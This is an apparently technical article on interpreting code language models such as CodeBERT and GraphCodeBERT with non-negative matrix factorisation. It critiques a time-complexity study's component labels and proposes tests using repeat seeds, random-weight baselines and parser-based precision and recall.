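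Massive activations are not specific to recent designs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) compared several kinds of feed-forward block, including the two-layer GELU version that GPT-2 and CodeBERT use, and found massive activations with all of them. Much smaller ones also appeared in a model with only attention.

These studies measured hidden states, so using them to explain a component in DistilGPT2's feed-forward activations is an inference. But suppose the feed-forward activations on the first token are also unusually large, say ten times as large as on any other token. The sum of squares in the first token's column is then a hundred times as large as in any other column. In a file of fifty tokens, that column accounts for 100 / (100 + 49), or about 67%, of the table's total sum of squares. An algorithm that minimises squared error can therefore greatly reduce its error by fitting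 this column with its own component, which leaves only nine of the ten components for the rest of the file.

Moudgalya and colleagues found a component for the start and end markers in their pictures of both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. In their smallest factorisation, this left two components for the program itself. An analyst could avoid this by removing the markers' columns before running NMF. Ecco's code does not remove them.

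### Components for positions

For the 2021 paper, Alammar factorised the activations of a model's first block on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One of the ten components seemed to correlate with pronouns. The same factorisation produced the components for the beginning, middle and end of a text, which Alammar attributed to neurons sensitive to position.

Later studies confirmed that such neurons exist. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for them in OPT, a family of open text generators, using texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a collection of mathematics problems and a collection of code. The measure was the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position,

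*I* = Σ *p*(*act*, *pos*) × log [ *p*(*act*, *pos*) / ( *p*(*act*) *p*(*pos*) ) ],

where *act* records whether the neuron is active and the sum runs over all combinations of activity and position. The result is zero if the neuron is equally likely to be active everywhere, and it grows as position becomes a better guide to the neuron's activity. Neurons above 0.05 counted as positional. If a neuron was active in the same range of positions in all three kinds of text, its activity could hardly be due to the content. Some neurons were active only on the first few tokens.

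*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applied the same test to GPT-2 and found positional neurons concentrated in the first three blocks. This fits Alammar's example, which came from the first block. If CodeBERT resembles GPT-2 in this respect, a picture made from all its blocks includes the ones where positional neurons are most common.

### What Moudgalya and colleagues factorised

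The main task in *TASTY* is to predict a program's time complexity, which is how its running time grows with the size of its input. For example, going through a list once takes linear time, and comparing every pair of elements takes quadratic time. Moudgalya and colleagues collected 1,410 C++ programs and 1,373 Python programs from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks and labelled them with seven classes, from constant time to NP-hard. They also used CodeComplex, an existing collection of 3,803 labelled Java programs.

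Moudgalya and colleagues added a linear output layer to each language model and trained it to predict the class. GraphCodeBERT was the most accurate model on all three collections, with 92.1% on Java, 78.3% on C++ and 77.9% on Python. Older systems had relied on hand-designed features, such as the number of loops and the depth of nesting. The researchers used NMF to see what their trained models had learned without such features.

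Moudgalya and colleagues contradict themselves about which activations they factorised. They write that they applied NMF to the neurons across the feed-forward layers, but then equate these with the classification head, which is a separate output layer that predicts the complexity class. They almost certainly factorised the feed-forward activations inside the model's twelve blocks, because their figures shade individual tokens and are labelled "across all layers", "Layer 2 to 3" and "Layer 9 to 10". The classification head produces one prediction for the whole program, so it has no separate values for each token, and it is not divided into blocks.

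It is less clear how the models had been trained. Moudgalya and colleagues refer to "the trained models" and describe one GraphCodeBERT as trained on Python, although its original training covered six languages. They probably mean that they had already trained it to predict the complexity of Python programs. They did not repeat the factorisation on the original GraphCodeBERT, so a loop component could come from its original training or from later training on a task in which loops matter.

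### CodeBERT on "hello world"

The CodeBERT example that Moudgalya and colleagues discuss in most detail is a Java "hello world" program, which prints a greeting and does nothing else. The textbook version looks like this:

```java
public class HelloWorld {
    public static void main(String[] args) {
        System.out.println("Hello, World!");
    }
}
```

Using three components and all layers, they found one component for the start and end markers, one for whitespace such as new lines and tabs, and one for the main body of the functions. With eight components, they reported components for access modifiers, identifier names, parentheses and individual functions. They wrote that the number of components should depend on the length and complexity of the input, and varied it to reveal finer or broader patterns, but they gave no rule for choosing it.

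The function-body component in the smaller factorisation may simply cover all the visible text, which is what remains once the markers and whitespace have their own components. The textbook program has 26 tokens by a compiler's count, and 21 of them belong to the method `main`, so a component that covered all visible text equally would differ from a function component on only five tokens. A Java class with many fields outside its methods would make the two easy to tell apart.

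Moudgalya and colleagues linked component 7 of the larger factorisation to access modifiers, reporting that it was active at "public class" and "public static". If the program was the textbook version, the evidence is two occurrences of `public`, with no `private` or `protected` for comparison. The examples also don't show whether the component was active on `class` and `static`, which are not access modifiers.

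Known kinds of neurons could produce this pattern without any representation of access modifiers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons that respond to one particular token. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers and often have many near-duplicates. NMF would collect a set of near-duplicate neurons for `public` into a component. The same study found neurons that respond to the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6. Neurons of this kind could extend the shading to `class` and `static`, which both come directly after `public`. No one has checked whether CodeBERT has either kind of neuron for `public`, so the neuron weights would be worth examining.

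The component for identifier names is arguably better evidence of a category, although Moudgalya and colleagues leave it out of their conclusion. The textbook program contains seven different names (`HelloWorld`, `main`, `String`, `args`, `System`, `out` and `println`) with no shared spelling. A component that covers most of them must reflect something more general than a word, but it could simply reflect that they are neither keywords nor punctuation.

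*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) plotted the hidden states of several code models, including CodeBERT, placing similar ones close together. Tokens clustered by type rather than by their relations in the syntax tree. In Python, for example, `def`, the brackets and the colon belong to the same function header, but their clusters were not close to each other. Modifiers, identifiers, parentheses and whitespace are all token types in this sense, so it is unsurprising that NMF separates them. The result casts more doubt on components for whole functions, although hidden states are not feed-forward activations and the same study found syntactic relations with other methods.

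### Functions or stretches of text

The label "individual functions" is the hardest of the four to justify from such a short program. The textbook version has only one method, in the middle of the file between the class header and the final brace. The shading could therefore come from a component for the middle of the text, like the one in Alammar's prose example, although this is an inference.

 

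One weakness of the inference is that the study of OPT measured position over 2,048 tokens, while a "hello world" program occupies only the first few dozen. A neuron whose activity changes slowly over a long text would hardly vary within the program. Only neurons that distinguish early positions from one another could form a positional component here, and the best documented of these are active on the first few tokens, before the method begins. A component could also coincide with a function because of the function's vocabulary, or because attention has made the activations of neighbouring tokens more alike.

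Reordering the functions in a longer file would help to separate these explanations. A component for a particular part of the text would stay where it was, while a component tied to one function's content would move with that function. Movement alone would not show that a component represents functions in general. The component would also have to cover several functions with different content, and the phrase "individual functions" suggests that Moudgalya and colleagues saw separate components for separate functions.

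### Earlier and later layers

Moudgalya and colleagues also compared an early part of CodeBERT with a late one, using four components for each. They labelled the two pictures "2 to 3" and "9 to 10". If these labels follow Ecco's numbering, which starts at zero and excludes the end of a range, the first picture covers only the third block and the second only the tenth.

They reported that components from earlier layers varied more and had higher average weights, while those from later layers were smoother. The components nevertheless appeared to contain identical information. The difference in average weight is hard to interpret because components can be rescaled, but rescaling does not affect smoothness. By the later blocks, attention has mixed information between tokens more times, which could make neighbouring coefficients more similar.

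Four components can capture only the broadest differences between tokens. Markers and whitespace are distinct in every layer, and a factorisation this small could easily miss a change in how the model represents loops or modifiers. The finding that both layers convey the same information therefore may not conflict with the results of Yun and colleagues, whose components responded to spelling in early layers and to context in later ones.

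### Loops in C++ and Python

To study loops, Moudgalya and colleagues gave one C++ sample and one Python sample to the GraphCodeBERT model that they describe as trained on Python. They matched component 5 in the C++ sample and component 2 in the Python sample to for-loop structures. In both samples, component 1 covered the start and end markers.

GraphCodeBERT's original training did not include C++, but it did include Java, where a counting loop is usually written in the same way:

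```cpp
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
```

Python's loops look different, as in `for i in range(n):`, but they also begin with `for`, so a component that responded only to that word would appear in both samples. Moudgalya and colleagues do not specify whether "for-loop structures" means that their components covered the keyword, the header or the whole body of the loop.

The two components also come from separate factorisations, so they could consist of entirely different neurons. Both factorisations use the same model, so if they cover the same blocks, their neuron weights are lists of equal length that an analyst can compare directly. Writing *w* for the weights of the C++ component and *u* for those of the Python component, the cosine similarity is

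cos(*w*, *u*) = (*w* · *u*) / (‖*w*‖ ‖*u*‖).

The cosine similarity between two components ranges from 0, when they have no neurons in common, to 1, when their weights are proportional. A high value for the two loop components and low values for other pairs would support the idea of a shared loop pattern. Moudgalya and colleagues compared only the shading.

### Weak transfer between languages

*TASTY* also compares languages, with much less encouraging results. Moudgalya and colleagues trained models to predict the complexity of Java programs, then tested them on Python and C++ without further training. They expected code models to do well because the languages share constructs such as loops, methods and conditionals. The table includes two simple baselines and CodeT5, a larger code model whose training also covered C and C#.

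| | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on C++ |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.13% | 23.54% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 23.96% | 18.22% |
| CodeBERT | 19.37% | 16.80% |
| CodeT5 | 18.06% | 12.05% |
| Random choice among seven classes | 14.28% | 14.28% |
| Always answering "linear" | 54.6% | 55.8% |

GraphCodeBERT had reached 92.1% on Java, so it lost most of its accuracy. It did better than random choice but far worse than always answering "linear", which would be correct for more than half of the GeeksforGeeks programs. BERT, which was pretrained only on English text, did better than all three code models.

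The transfer results do not establish that GraphCodeBERT lacks a common representation of loops. The model with the loop components had apparently trained on Python, whereas the models in the transfer test had trained on Java. The training and test programs in the transfer test also differed in more than language. About 12% of the CodeComplex programs are linear, so a model trained on them would learn to predict "linear" much less often than is correct for the GeeksforGeeks programs. The GeeksforGeeks programs also usually include extra code that runs the main function on test inputs, while the Java collection had been processed to remove unused code.

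Recognising a loop is only a small part of predicting complexity. *TASTY* opens with a Python function that rotates a list with a `for` loop inside a `while` loop, labelled quadratic. If the two loops ran one after the other, the running time would be linear. A loop that always runs ten times adds only a constant amount. A model could identify every loop correctly in both languages and still predict the wrong complexity, either because it misses how the loops combine or because its output layer relies on patterns that exist only in Java.

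Conversely, a visible loop component does not show that the model uses it to predict complexity. Constant-time programs often need no loop, so a model that relies on detecting loops should classify them easily. GraphCodeBERT classified none of the constant-time C++ programs correctly and only 8.5% of the Python ones, even after training on the same language. This is weak evidence because each test set had only about seven such programs and the class was rare in training. Moudgalya and colleagues also found the low accuracy surprising.

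### From a picture to a hypothesis

Moudgalya and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that NMF solutions are not unique and that "we can get dissimilar results across different iterations". They did not report how many runs they made, how much the components differed or how they chose the runs in the figures. If they used the published Ecco code unchanged, repeated runs on the same input would have been identical, so they must have either seen the variation some other way or meant the remark as a general warning.

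Their conclusion is firmer than this caveat suggests. They write in the analysis that components "appear to encode" similar things in the two languages, then conclude, without further evidence, that NMF demonstrates that language models can identify for loops, access modifiers and individual functions. The programs are few and informally selected, and people labelled the components by eye. They report no count of how often a component was active outside its supposed construct or inactive within it, and no score against a syntax tree.

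Alammar's advice to treat visualisations as a source of testable hypotheses implies a different next step. An analyst who suspects that component 7 represents access modifiers can keep its neuron weights and apply them to new programs. With the neuron matrix *W* fixed, the coefficients *H*′ for a new activation table *V*′ come from

minimising ‖*V*′ − *WH*′‖² subject to *H*′ ≥ 0.

Only one matrix is now unknown, so poor local minima are no longer a problem. Scikit-learn does this calculation with the `transform` function of a fitted model, and Ecco keeps the fitted model. The analyst could predict that component 7 will be active on `private` and `protected` in a hundred other Java files and inactive on other keywords, then count the failures. Factorising each file anew would be a weaker test, because the analyst could choose a different component every time.

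### NMF on code models since 2023

No later study appears to have taken this step, or even to have applied plain NMF to a code model's activations. The technique was never common for language models. In August 2021, the month Alammar presented the Ecco paper, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) surveyed the field and found no research that used matrix factorisation on them. It also warned that choosing the number of groups was not straightforward. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) listed NMF among methods no longer predominant for breaking down language models.

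Researchers who study code models have turned to other methods. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) clusters token activations, assigning each token to one group instead of describing it as a sum of components. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) examines single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. By its count, these models have about 1.5 million and 4.8 million neurons, compared with the 36,864 feed-forward neurons in CodeBERT. For a fifty-token program, an activation table covering all of the larger model's neurons would have about 240 million cells.

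The method's closest descendant is the Semi-NMF that Shafran and colleagues developed for general language models. It links each neuron group directly to the rest of the model, which Ecco's pictures do not do. Multiplying a component's neuron weights by the second feed-forward matrix, W₂, gives the vector that the group adds to the hidden state. An analyst can then examine a component's effect on later blocks as well as the tokens on which it is active.

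## Repeat runs and null models: does a component come from the model or from the text?

If a component is active on every `for` in a program, the simplest explanation is that the token is the same each time. A transformer gives identical tokens similar activations even before training, and NMF groups tokens with similar activations. A component that neatly matches loops or modifiers can therefore come from repetition in the text, even if the model has learned no grammar.

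### Repeated tokens in an untrained model

We can estimate the size of this effect for an untrained copy of CodeBERT. The model's input for each token is the sum of a random vector for the token and a random vector for its position, of about equal length. Two occurrences of `for` share the token vector but not the position vector, so we expect a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between them, compared with 0 for two different tokens. The random matrix W₁ roughly preserves these angles. If we ignore attention and treat GELU as a cut-off that sets negative values to zero, two inputs at an angle θ lead to feed-forward activations with an expected similarity of

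[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

This gives 0.61 for two occurrences of `for` and 0.32 for two different tokens, so a component that covers all the occurrences of `for` will usually reduce the error more than one that covers an arbitrary set of tokens.

NMF can even produce a component for `public` without a model. Suppose the data is a table of token identities for the textbook "hello world" program from the previous section, with a row for each distinct token and a 1 wherever that token occurs. If the program is split into tokens as a compiler would split it, `public`, `.`, `(`, `)`, `{` and `}` each occur twice, and the other 14 tokens occur once. A component for a repeated token removes two units of squared error, compared with one for any other token. The best factorisation with six components therefore has one for each repeated token, including `public`, the only repeated word.

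Unlike a compiler's, CodeBERT's tokeniser has separate entries for `public` with and without a space in front. The `public` in "public class" and the one in "public static" therefore count as the same token only if the programmer indented the second with a tab. This may well have been the case in the program Moudgalya and colleagues used, since they reported a whitespace component that covered tabs. Their access-modifier component was active at both phrases, which is close to what the table of token identities gives.

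Repetition could most easily explain components for keywords, brackets, whitespace and markers, because spelling alone identifies these constructs. It is a weaker explanation for a component that covers `public`, `private` and `protected` but no other keywords, since these three have unrelated vectors in an untrained model. In loop headers, repetition explains shading on `for`, but it would not explain stronger shading on the bracket after `for` than on other opening brackets.

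Components that match whole functions are less affected by this problem, although repeated variable names can still make a component activate on scattered parts of a function. The main alternative explanation is that these components track position in the text. An untrained copy of the model is a poor test of this because its position vectors are random, so neighbouring positions have nothing in common, whereas a trained model may have learned to represent them similarly. A function component that disappears in the untrained copy could therefore still be tracking the middle of the text.

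### Transformers with random weights

The most direct evidence on untrained models comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which resemble NMF in rebuilding activations from patterns with non-negative strengths. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the hidden states of Pythia, a family of text generators, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

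- the model as it was before training;
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a copy with the same replacement everywhere except the token vectors.

As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. This fits the repetition explanation, although the control removes all information about the text, not just the similarity between repeated words.

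The features are more informative than the scores. Most features in the random models were active on one token or a few. In a copy with trained token vectors but otherwise random weights, a feature in layer 12 was active on the word "small" in each of its top three examples, but the language model described it as a feature for adjectives of size. Labelling a component "access modifiers" on the basis of two occurrences of `public` overgeneralises in the same way.

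Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find things in trained models that they don't find in random ones. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this spread increased with depth only in the trained models. Some features of the trained models covered many different words and still matched their descriptions. A high average score can hide such features among simpler ones.

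Defenders of SAEs can also cite experiments in which random models did clearly worse. Anthropic's 2023 study found that description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and a study of chess-playing transformers found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models. Heap and colleagues reply that board games differ from text, because a useful chess concept need not be rare in the way most words are. They did find lower scores for random versions of their smallest models. CodeBERT is close to those models in size, so its trained and random versions might be easier to tell apart. But someone who names components from a single program has far less evidence than those scores are based on.

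The random-weight results therefore most undermine component names that rest on one repeated word. Components that cover differently spelled members of a category, or separate identical tokens by context, are less affected because these properties were rare in the random models.

### Random parts in the method

A second kind of null model leaves the transformer intact and randomises part of the decomposition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition has found the patterns that generated the data.

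Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter language model. In the strongest baseline, each feature had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying concepts from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). SAEs with fixed random directions did worse on several tests. The researchers present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a conclusive case against SAEs.

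The near-match may not carry over to NMF. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 features, enough that some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Such chance matches are much less likely with ten NMF components. An analyst could check by fixing ten random neuron groups, fitting only their coefficients, and asking someone to name the results without knowing which groups were random.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Randomising the transformer's weights tests whether a pattern depends on what the model learned, while using random parts in the decomposition tests whether a good score depends on what the decomposition learned.

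### Different seeds, different features

A component that depends on the random starting values of the search is a poor candidate for a unit of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity, once using the weights that detect features and once using the weights that rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

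For SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the output of a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared between runs. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Many unshared features had convincing descriptions, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run. One such feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 on its description test but had a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the other run.

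Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on hidden states from GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature of one SAE, the share of the other 95 that contained a similar feature. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features but only 11% of descriptions of stable ones, which more often referred to phrases. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although descriptions could still score highly. Repeat runs of SAEs can therefore show a difference between a trained and a random model that description scores may not.

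The unstable features rarely returned individually, but the space they spanned together was similar from run to run, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data by placing 20 features in a shared two-dimensional space, where each returned in only about a quarter of runs. Different runs had divided the same space in different ways. The earlier discussion of uniqueness gave a similar example, in which several pairs of components fitted the keyword table exactly.

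Estimates of stability vary widely between studies. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1–3.9% of features had a unique match in another run. The matching rule alone may not explain such a low figure, because Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches whether or not they required one-to-one pairs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93.3% of features matched between pairs of runs for an SAE with just 15 features. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries. Ecco's default of ten components is much closer to 15 than to 131,000, so the lowest SAE match rates are probably a poor guide to the stability of NMF.

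The study of NMF on images by Khalafyan and colleagues is more encouraging still. They factorised a collection of face photographs into 36 components twice, using different seeds, and paired the components one to one. The median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between paired components was 0.017, while different components from the same run were on average more than 0.64 apart. Most of the components were therefore nearly the same in both runs.

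However, the worst pair had a distance of 0.99, so at least one component had no counterpart. A report that picks out a single component, such as a loop component, needs to give the distance for that component, because a good median is little evidence that any particular component has a close match.

Khalafyan and colleagues also divided the photographs into two equal groups and flipped the brightness of a quarter of the pixels in one group. The median distance between components from the two groups was 0.064 with 36 components, 0.196 with 72 and 0.275 with 108, so the components became more sensitive to noise as their number grew. Their samples contained at least 1,500 photographs, whereas a short program has a few dozen tokens, so it remains an open question whether code components are as stable.

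### Why a fixed seed proves little

Ecco always uses seed 0, so a second run reproduces the first even if every other seed would lead to different components. Repeating the run therefore adds no evidence that the components are stable. That evidence comes from runs that find the same components from different starting points.

Research on SAEs has already encountered this problem. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) introduced a constraint that keeps each feature within the range of the data, and reported better agreement between runs on vision models. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that those runs had started with identical features, so the distance between them was zero before training. When they trained constrained SAEs on Pythia-160M from different random starts, the average distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while unconstrained SAEs reached about 0.17.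 The constraint slowed convergence, and the reported agreement came largely from the shared start.

Ecco's fixed seed could have a milder version of the same effect across programs. For a given set of blocks and number of components, current versions of scikit-learn always draw the same starting neuron weights from seed 0, apart from an overall scale. If the loop components from a C++ program and a Python program have similar neuron weights, part of that similarity could come from the shared starting weights. An analyst can avoid this by using different seeds for the two programs.

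### A test for code components

These studies suggest a test that an analyst could run on CodeBERT:

1. Record the activation table for a program, remove the columns for the start and end markers, and choose the number of components.
2. Run NMF with, say, 21 different seeds by calling scikit-learn directly. Note the error of each run, because a component that is missing only from badly fitting runs is less of a concern.
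3. Pair the components of the first run one to one with those of every other run, maximising the total cosine similarity of their neuron weights.
4. For each component, calculate the share of the other runs in which it has a match. Require similar coefficients as well as similar neuron weights.
5. Repeat the factorisation on about ten copies of CodeBERT with random weights, and on ten more that keep the trained token and position vectors.
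6. Factorise the table of token identities with the same number of components.

The similarity threshold in steps 3 and 4 should be well above the similarity between different components of the same run. SAE studies commonly use 0.7, but NMF components contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated ones have some similarity. Brzozowski and Chung found a related problem in their starting features, whose average similarity fell from 0.36 to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean of the data.

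Neuron weights can't be used to compare CodeBERT with a random copy, because neuron 500 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in the other. So in steps 5 and 6, the analyst has to compare coefficients on the same tokens instead.

Suppose the first run has components that look like detectors of `for`, loop-header brackets and a function. In this example all the numbers are invented. The similarities of their neuron weights to those of the second run are:

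| First run | Second run, component 1 | Second run, component 2 | Second run, component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Loop-header brackets | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Function | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The best pairing has similarities of 0.98, 0.91 and 0.58. With a threshold of 0.8, the `for` and bracket components have a match and the function component does not. If the `for` component has a match in all 20 comparisons, the bracket component in 18 and the function component in 5, the analyst should drop the claim about functions, or at least report that it depends on the seed.

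For the two stable components, the next step is to compare coefficients. The program contains two loop headers and a call to `sum`, and the invented coefficients on six of its tokens are:

| Component | `for` | `(` | `for` | `(` | `sum` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for`, CodeBERT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `for`, random copy | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| `for`, token identities | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
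| Brackets, CodeBERT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Brackets, random copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Brackets, token identities | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The `for` component is perfectly stable across runs, but the random copy and the token identities produce almost the same component, so it gives no evidence of learned structure. A stability check could not have revealed this, because a table with strongly repeated tokens can give the same components from every seed. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out more generally that recurrence across runs does not validate a feature's meaning.

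The bracket component's coefficients have a cosine similarity of 0.89 to those from the token identities, so an analyst who relied on that number might dismiss the component. But the two differ on the last bracket, where CodeBERT's component has a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 1. The table of token identities cannot reproduce this lower coefficient, because its columns for the three brackets are identical. If none of the random copies reproduced it either, training would be the likely source. The copies that keep the trained token and position vectors would then help to show whether those vectors are enough to produce it or the later weights matter too.

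No published study appears to have run this test on NMF components from any language model, including code models. It is therefore unknown how often the loop, modifier and function components that Moudgalya and colleagues reported would reappear in repeat runs, and nobody has compared them with components from an untrained CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT.

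## Corpus studies that check unsupervised groups against the syntax tree

Repeat runs can show that a component is stable, and comparison with an untrained model can show that it depends on training, but neither can show that it matches the same construct in other programs. To test that, an analyst can run a model on thousands of programs, use a parser to label every token, and count how often the component and the labels agree. No such test exists for NMF, so the closest evidence comes from studies that cluster hidden states or examine single neurons.

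### Precision, recall and coverage

Suppose a component is active on 40 tokens in a corpus. Of these, 30 are in loop headers, and the corpus contains 120 loop-header tokens in all. Then

precision = 30 / 40 = 0.75

recall = 30 / 120 = 0.25

Precision is the share of the component's active tokens that belong to the construct, and recall is the share of the construct's tokens on which the component is active. Three quarters of this component's active tokens are in loop headers, but it is active on only a quarter of all loop-header tokens.

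Recall helps distinguish a component for loop headers from one for the word `for`. If the 120 tokens make up 15 headers of eight tokens each, a component active only on `for` has a precision of 1 but a recall of 15 / 120 = 0.125.

Whether a precision score is good also depends on how common the construct is. In a corpus of 2,000 tokens, 40 tokens picked at random would have a precision of about 0.06 for loop headers, so 0.75 is a good score. It would be much less impressive for a category that makes up half of all tokens, where random picks would score about 0.5.

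NMF coefficients vary continuously, so the analyst needs a threshold above which a component counts as active. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision. Because components can be rescaled, the threshold should be relative, for example a fixed share of the component's largest coefficient. The analyst should choose the threshold on one set of programs and calculate precision and recall on another.

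The coverage of a set of components is the share of syntactic categories that at least one component matches well enough. If the parser distinguishes 20 categories and the components match eight of them, coverage is 0.4.

Scoring a component for a span, such as a loop body, takes an extra step. The parser labels the `x` in `total += x` only as an "identifier", meaning a name, so the analyst has to look further up the syntax tree to find and mark every token inside a loop body.

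### 350 clusters per model

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* comes closest to such a test. Its method, Code Concept Analysis, sorts a model's hidden states into clusters and compares each cluster with parser labels for single tokens. The researchers applied it to CodeBERT, to UniXcoder (a related encoder whose training also used syntax trees) and to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a larger model that generates code. The procedure has four steps:

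1. Run the model on programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems, and record the hidden state of every token.
2. Discard every token that occurs more than 15,000 times.
3. Divide the remaining hidden states into 350 clusters with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. Give a cluster a syntactic label if at least 90% of its tokens have that label.

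The main text gives the sample as 30,000 snippets, but the appendix gives about 4,000. The smaller number seems more plausible because about 310,000 tokens remained after the second step, which would be nearly 80 per snippet for 4,000 snippets but about ten for 30,000.

One cluster contained `public`, `private` and `protected`. This is better evidence of a category than TASTY's access-modifier component, because the cluster groups three keywords that are spelled differently. Other clusters grouped comparison operators such as `<` and `==`, mathematical functions such as `abs` and `floor`, and the words that begin a function in different languages, such as `function` in JavaScript and `def` in Python.

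The table gives results for the models' final layers. Some of the models were fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task).

| Model | Clusters with a label (of 350) | Different labels found | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 328 | 36 | 50.0% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned to predict syntax labels | 341 | 55 | 76.4% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned to detect compilation errors | 306 | 25 | 34.7% |
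| CodeBERT, fine-tuned to identify the programming language | 295 | 21 | 12.7% |
| UniXcoder | 96 | 5 | 6.9% |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned to predict syntax labels | 343 | 48 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 274 | 20 | 27.8% |

The 12.7% is not comparable with the other CodeBERT percentages, because the labels for that task came from six languages.

For CodeBERT without fine-tuning, 328 of 350 clusters have a label, but they cover only half of the labels. On average, nine clusters share each label. If nine clusters divide a label's tokens equally, each can have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.11. The researchers counted a label as covered if at least one cluster consisted almost entirely of tokens with that label, however few of the label's tokens it contained. Their coverage therefore also measures precision, and they did not report recall.

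They also did not compare the clusters with random groups of tokens. Names probably make up much of the data left after the most frequent tokens were removed. If 85% of the tokens were identifiers, many arbitrary clusters would come close to the 90% threshold.

Many clusters in CodeBERT's last layer still reflected spelling. In about a third of the clusters, at least 80% of the tokens shared a prefix, and in 31%, at least 80% shared a suffix. One lexical cluster contained `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. A parser would label these as identifiers, but the cluster may exist only because they all end in 1.

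In TASTY, Moudgalya and colleagues probably trained their GraphCodeBERT to predict complexity before they factorised its activations. We can't assume that this training made constructs easier to recover, because training CodeBERT on syntax labels raised its coverage to 76%, but training it on compilation errors lowered coverage to 35%.

### Clusters without a clear role

The researchers also wanted names for what the tokens do in a program, which syntax labels don't provide. They used language models to name the clusters and reduced 1,724 raw names to 43 tags. Early prompts listed only the tokens, and the language model labelled `<` an opening bracket where it marked a type constraint. Adding the surrounding lines of code and worked examples improved the names. A person who names an NMF component from a list of its strongest tokens could make the same mistake.

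Twenty-one clusters received the tag "Unclear Behavioral Role". The researchers also describe clusters that mix control flow, error handling and names, and suggest that these capture interactions between several features. Another explanation is that k-means must assign every token to a cluster, so some clusters may just collect tokens that fit nowhere else.

### Renaming and reordering

To test whether the clusters depended on superficial details, the researchers rewrote programs without changing their behaviour and clustered the tokens again. They paired the old clusters with the new ones and measured each pair's overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both clusters divided by the number in either. The Cluster Sensitivity Index is 1 minus the average similarity, so 0 means the clusters did not change.

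| Change to the programs | Cluster Sensitivity Index |
|---|---|
| Negating Boolean expressions | 0.23 |
| Replacing `switch` with conditionals | 0.30 |
| Renaming identifiers | 0.32 |
| Inserting statements that do nothing | 0.42 |
| Reordering statements | 0.47 |

Two 100-token clusters share about 81 tokens at an index of 0.32 and about 69 at 0.47. Reordering and insertion had the largest effects. Both alter the positions and neighbours of many tokens, so some clusters may partly track position.

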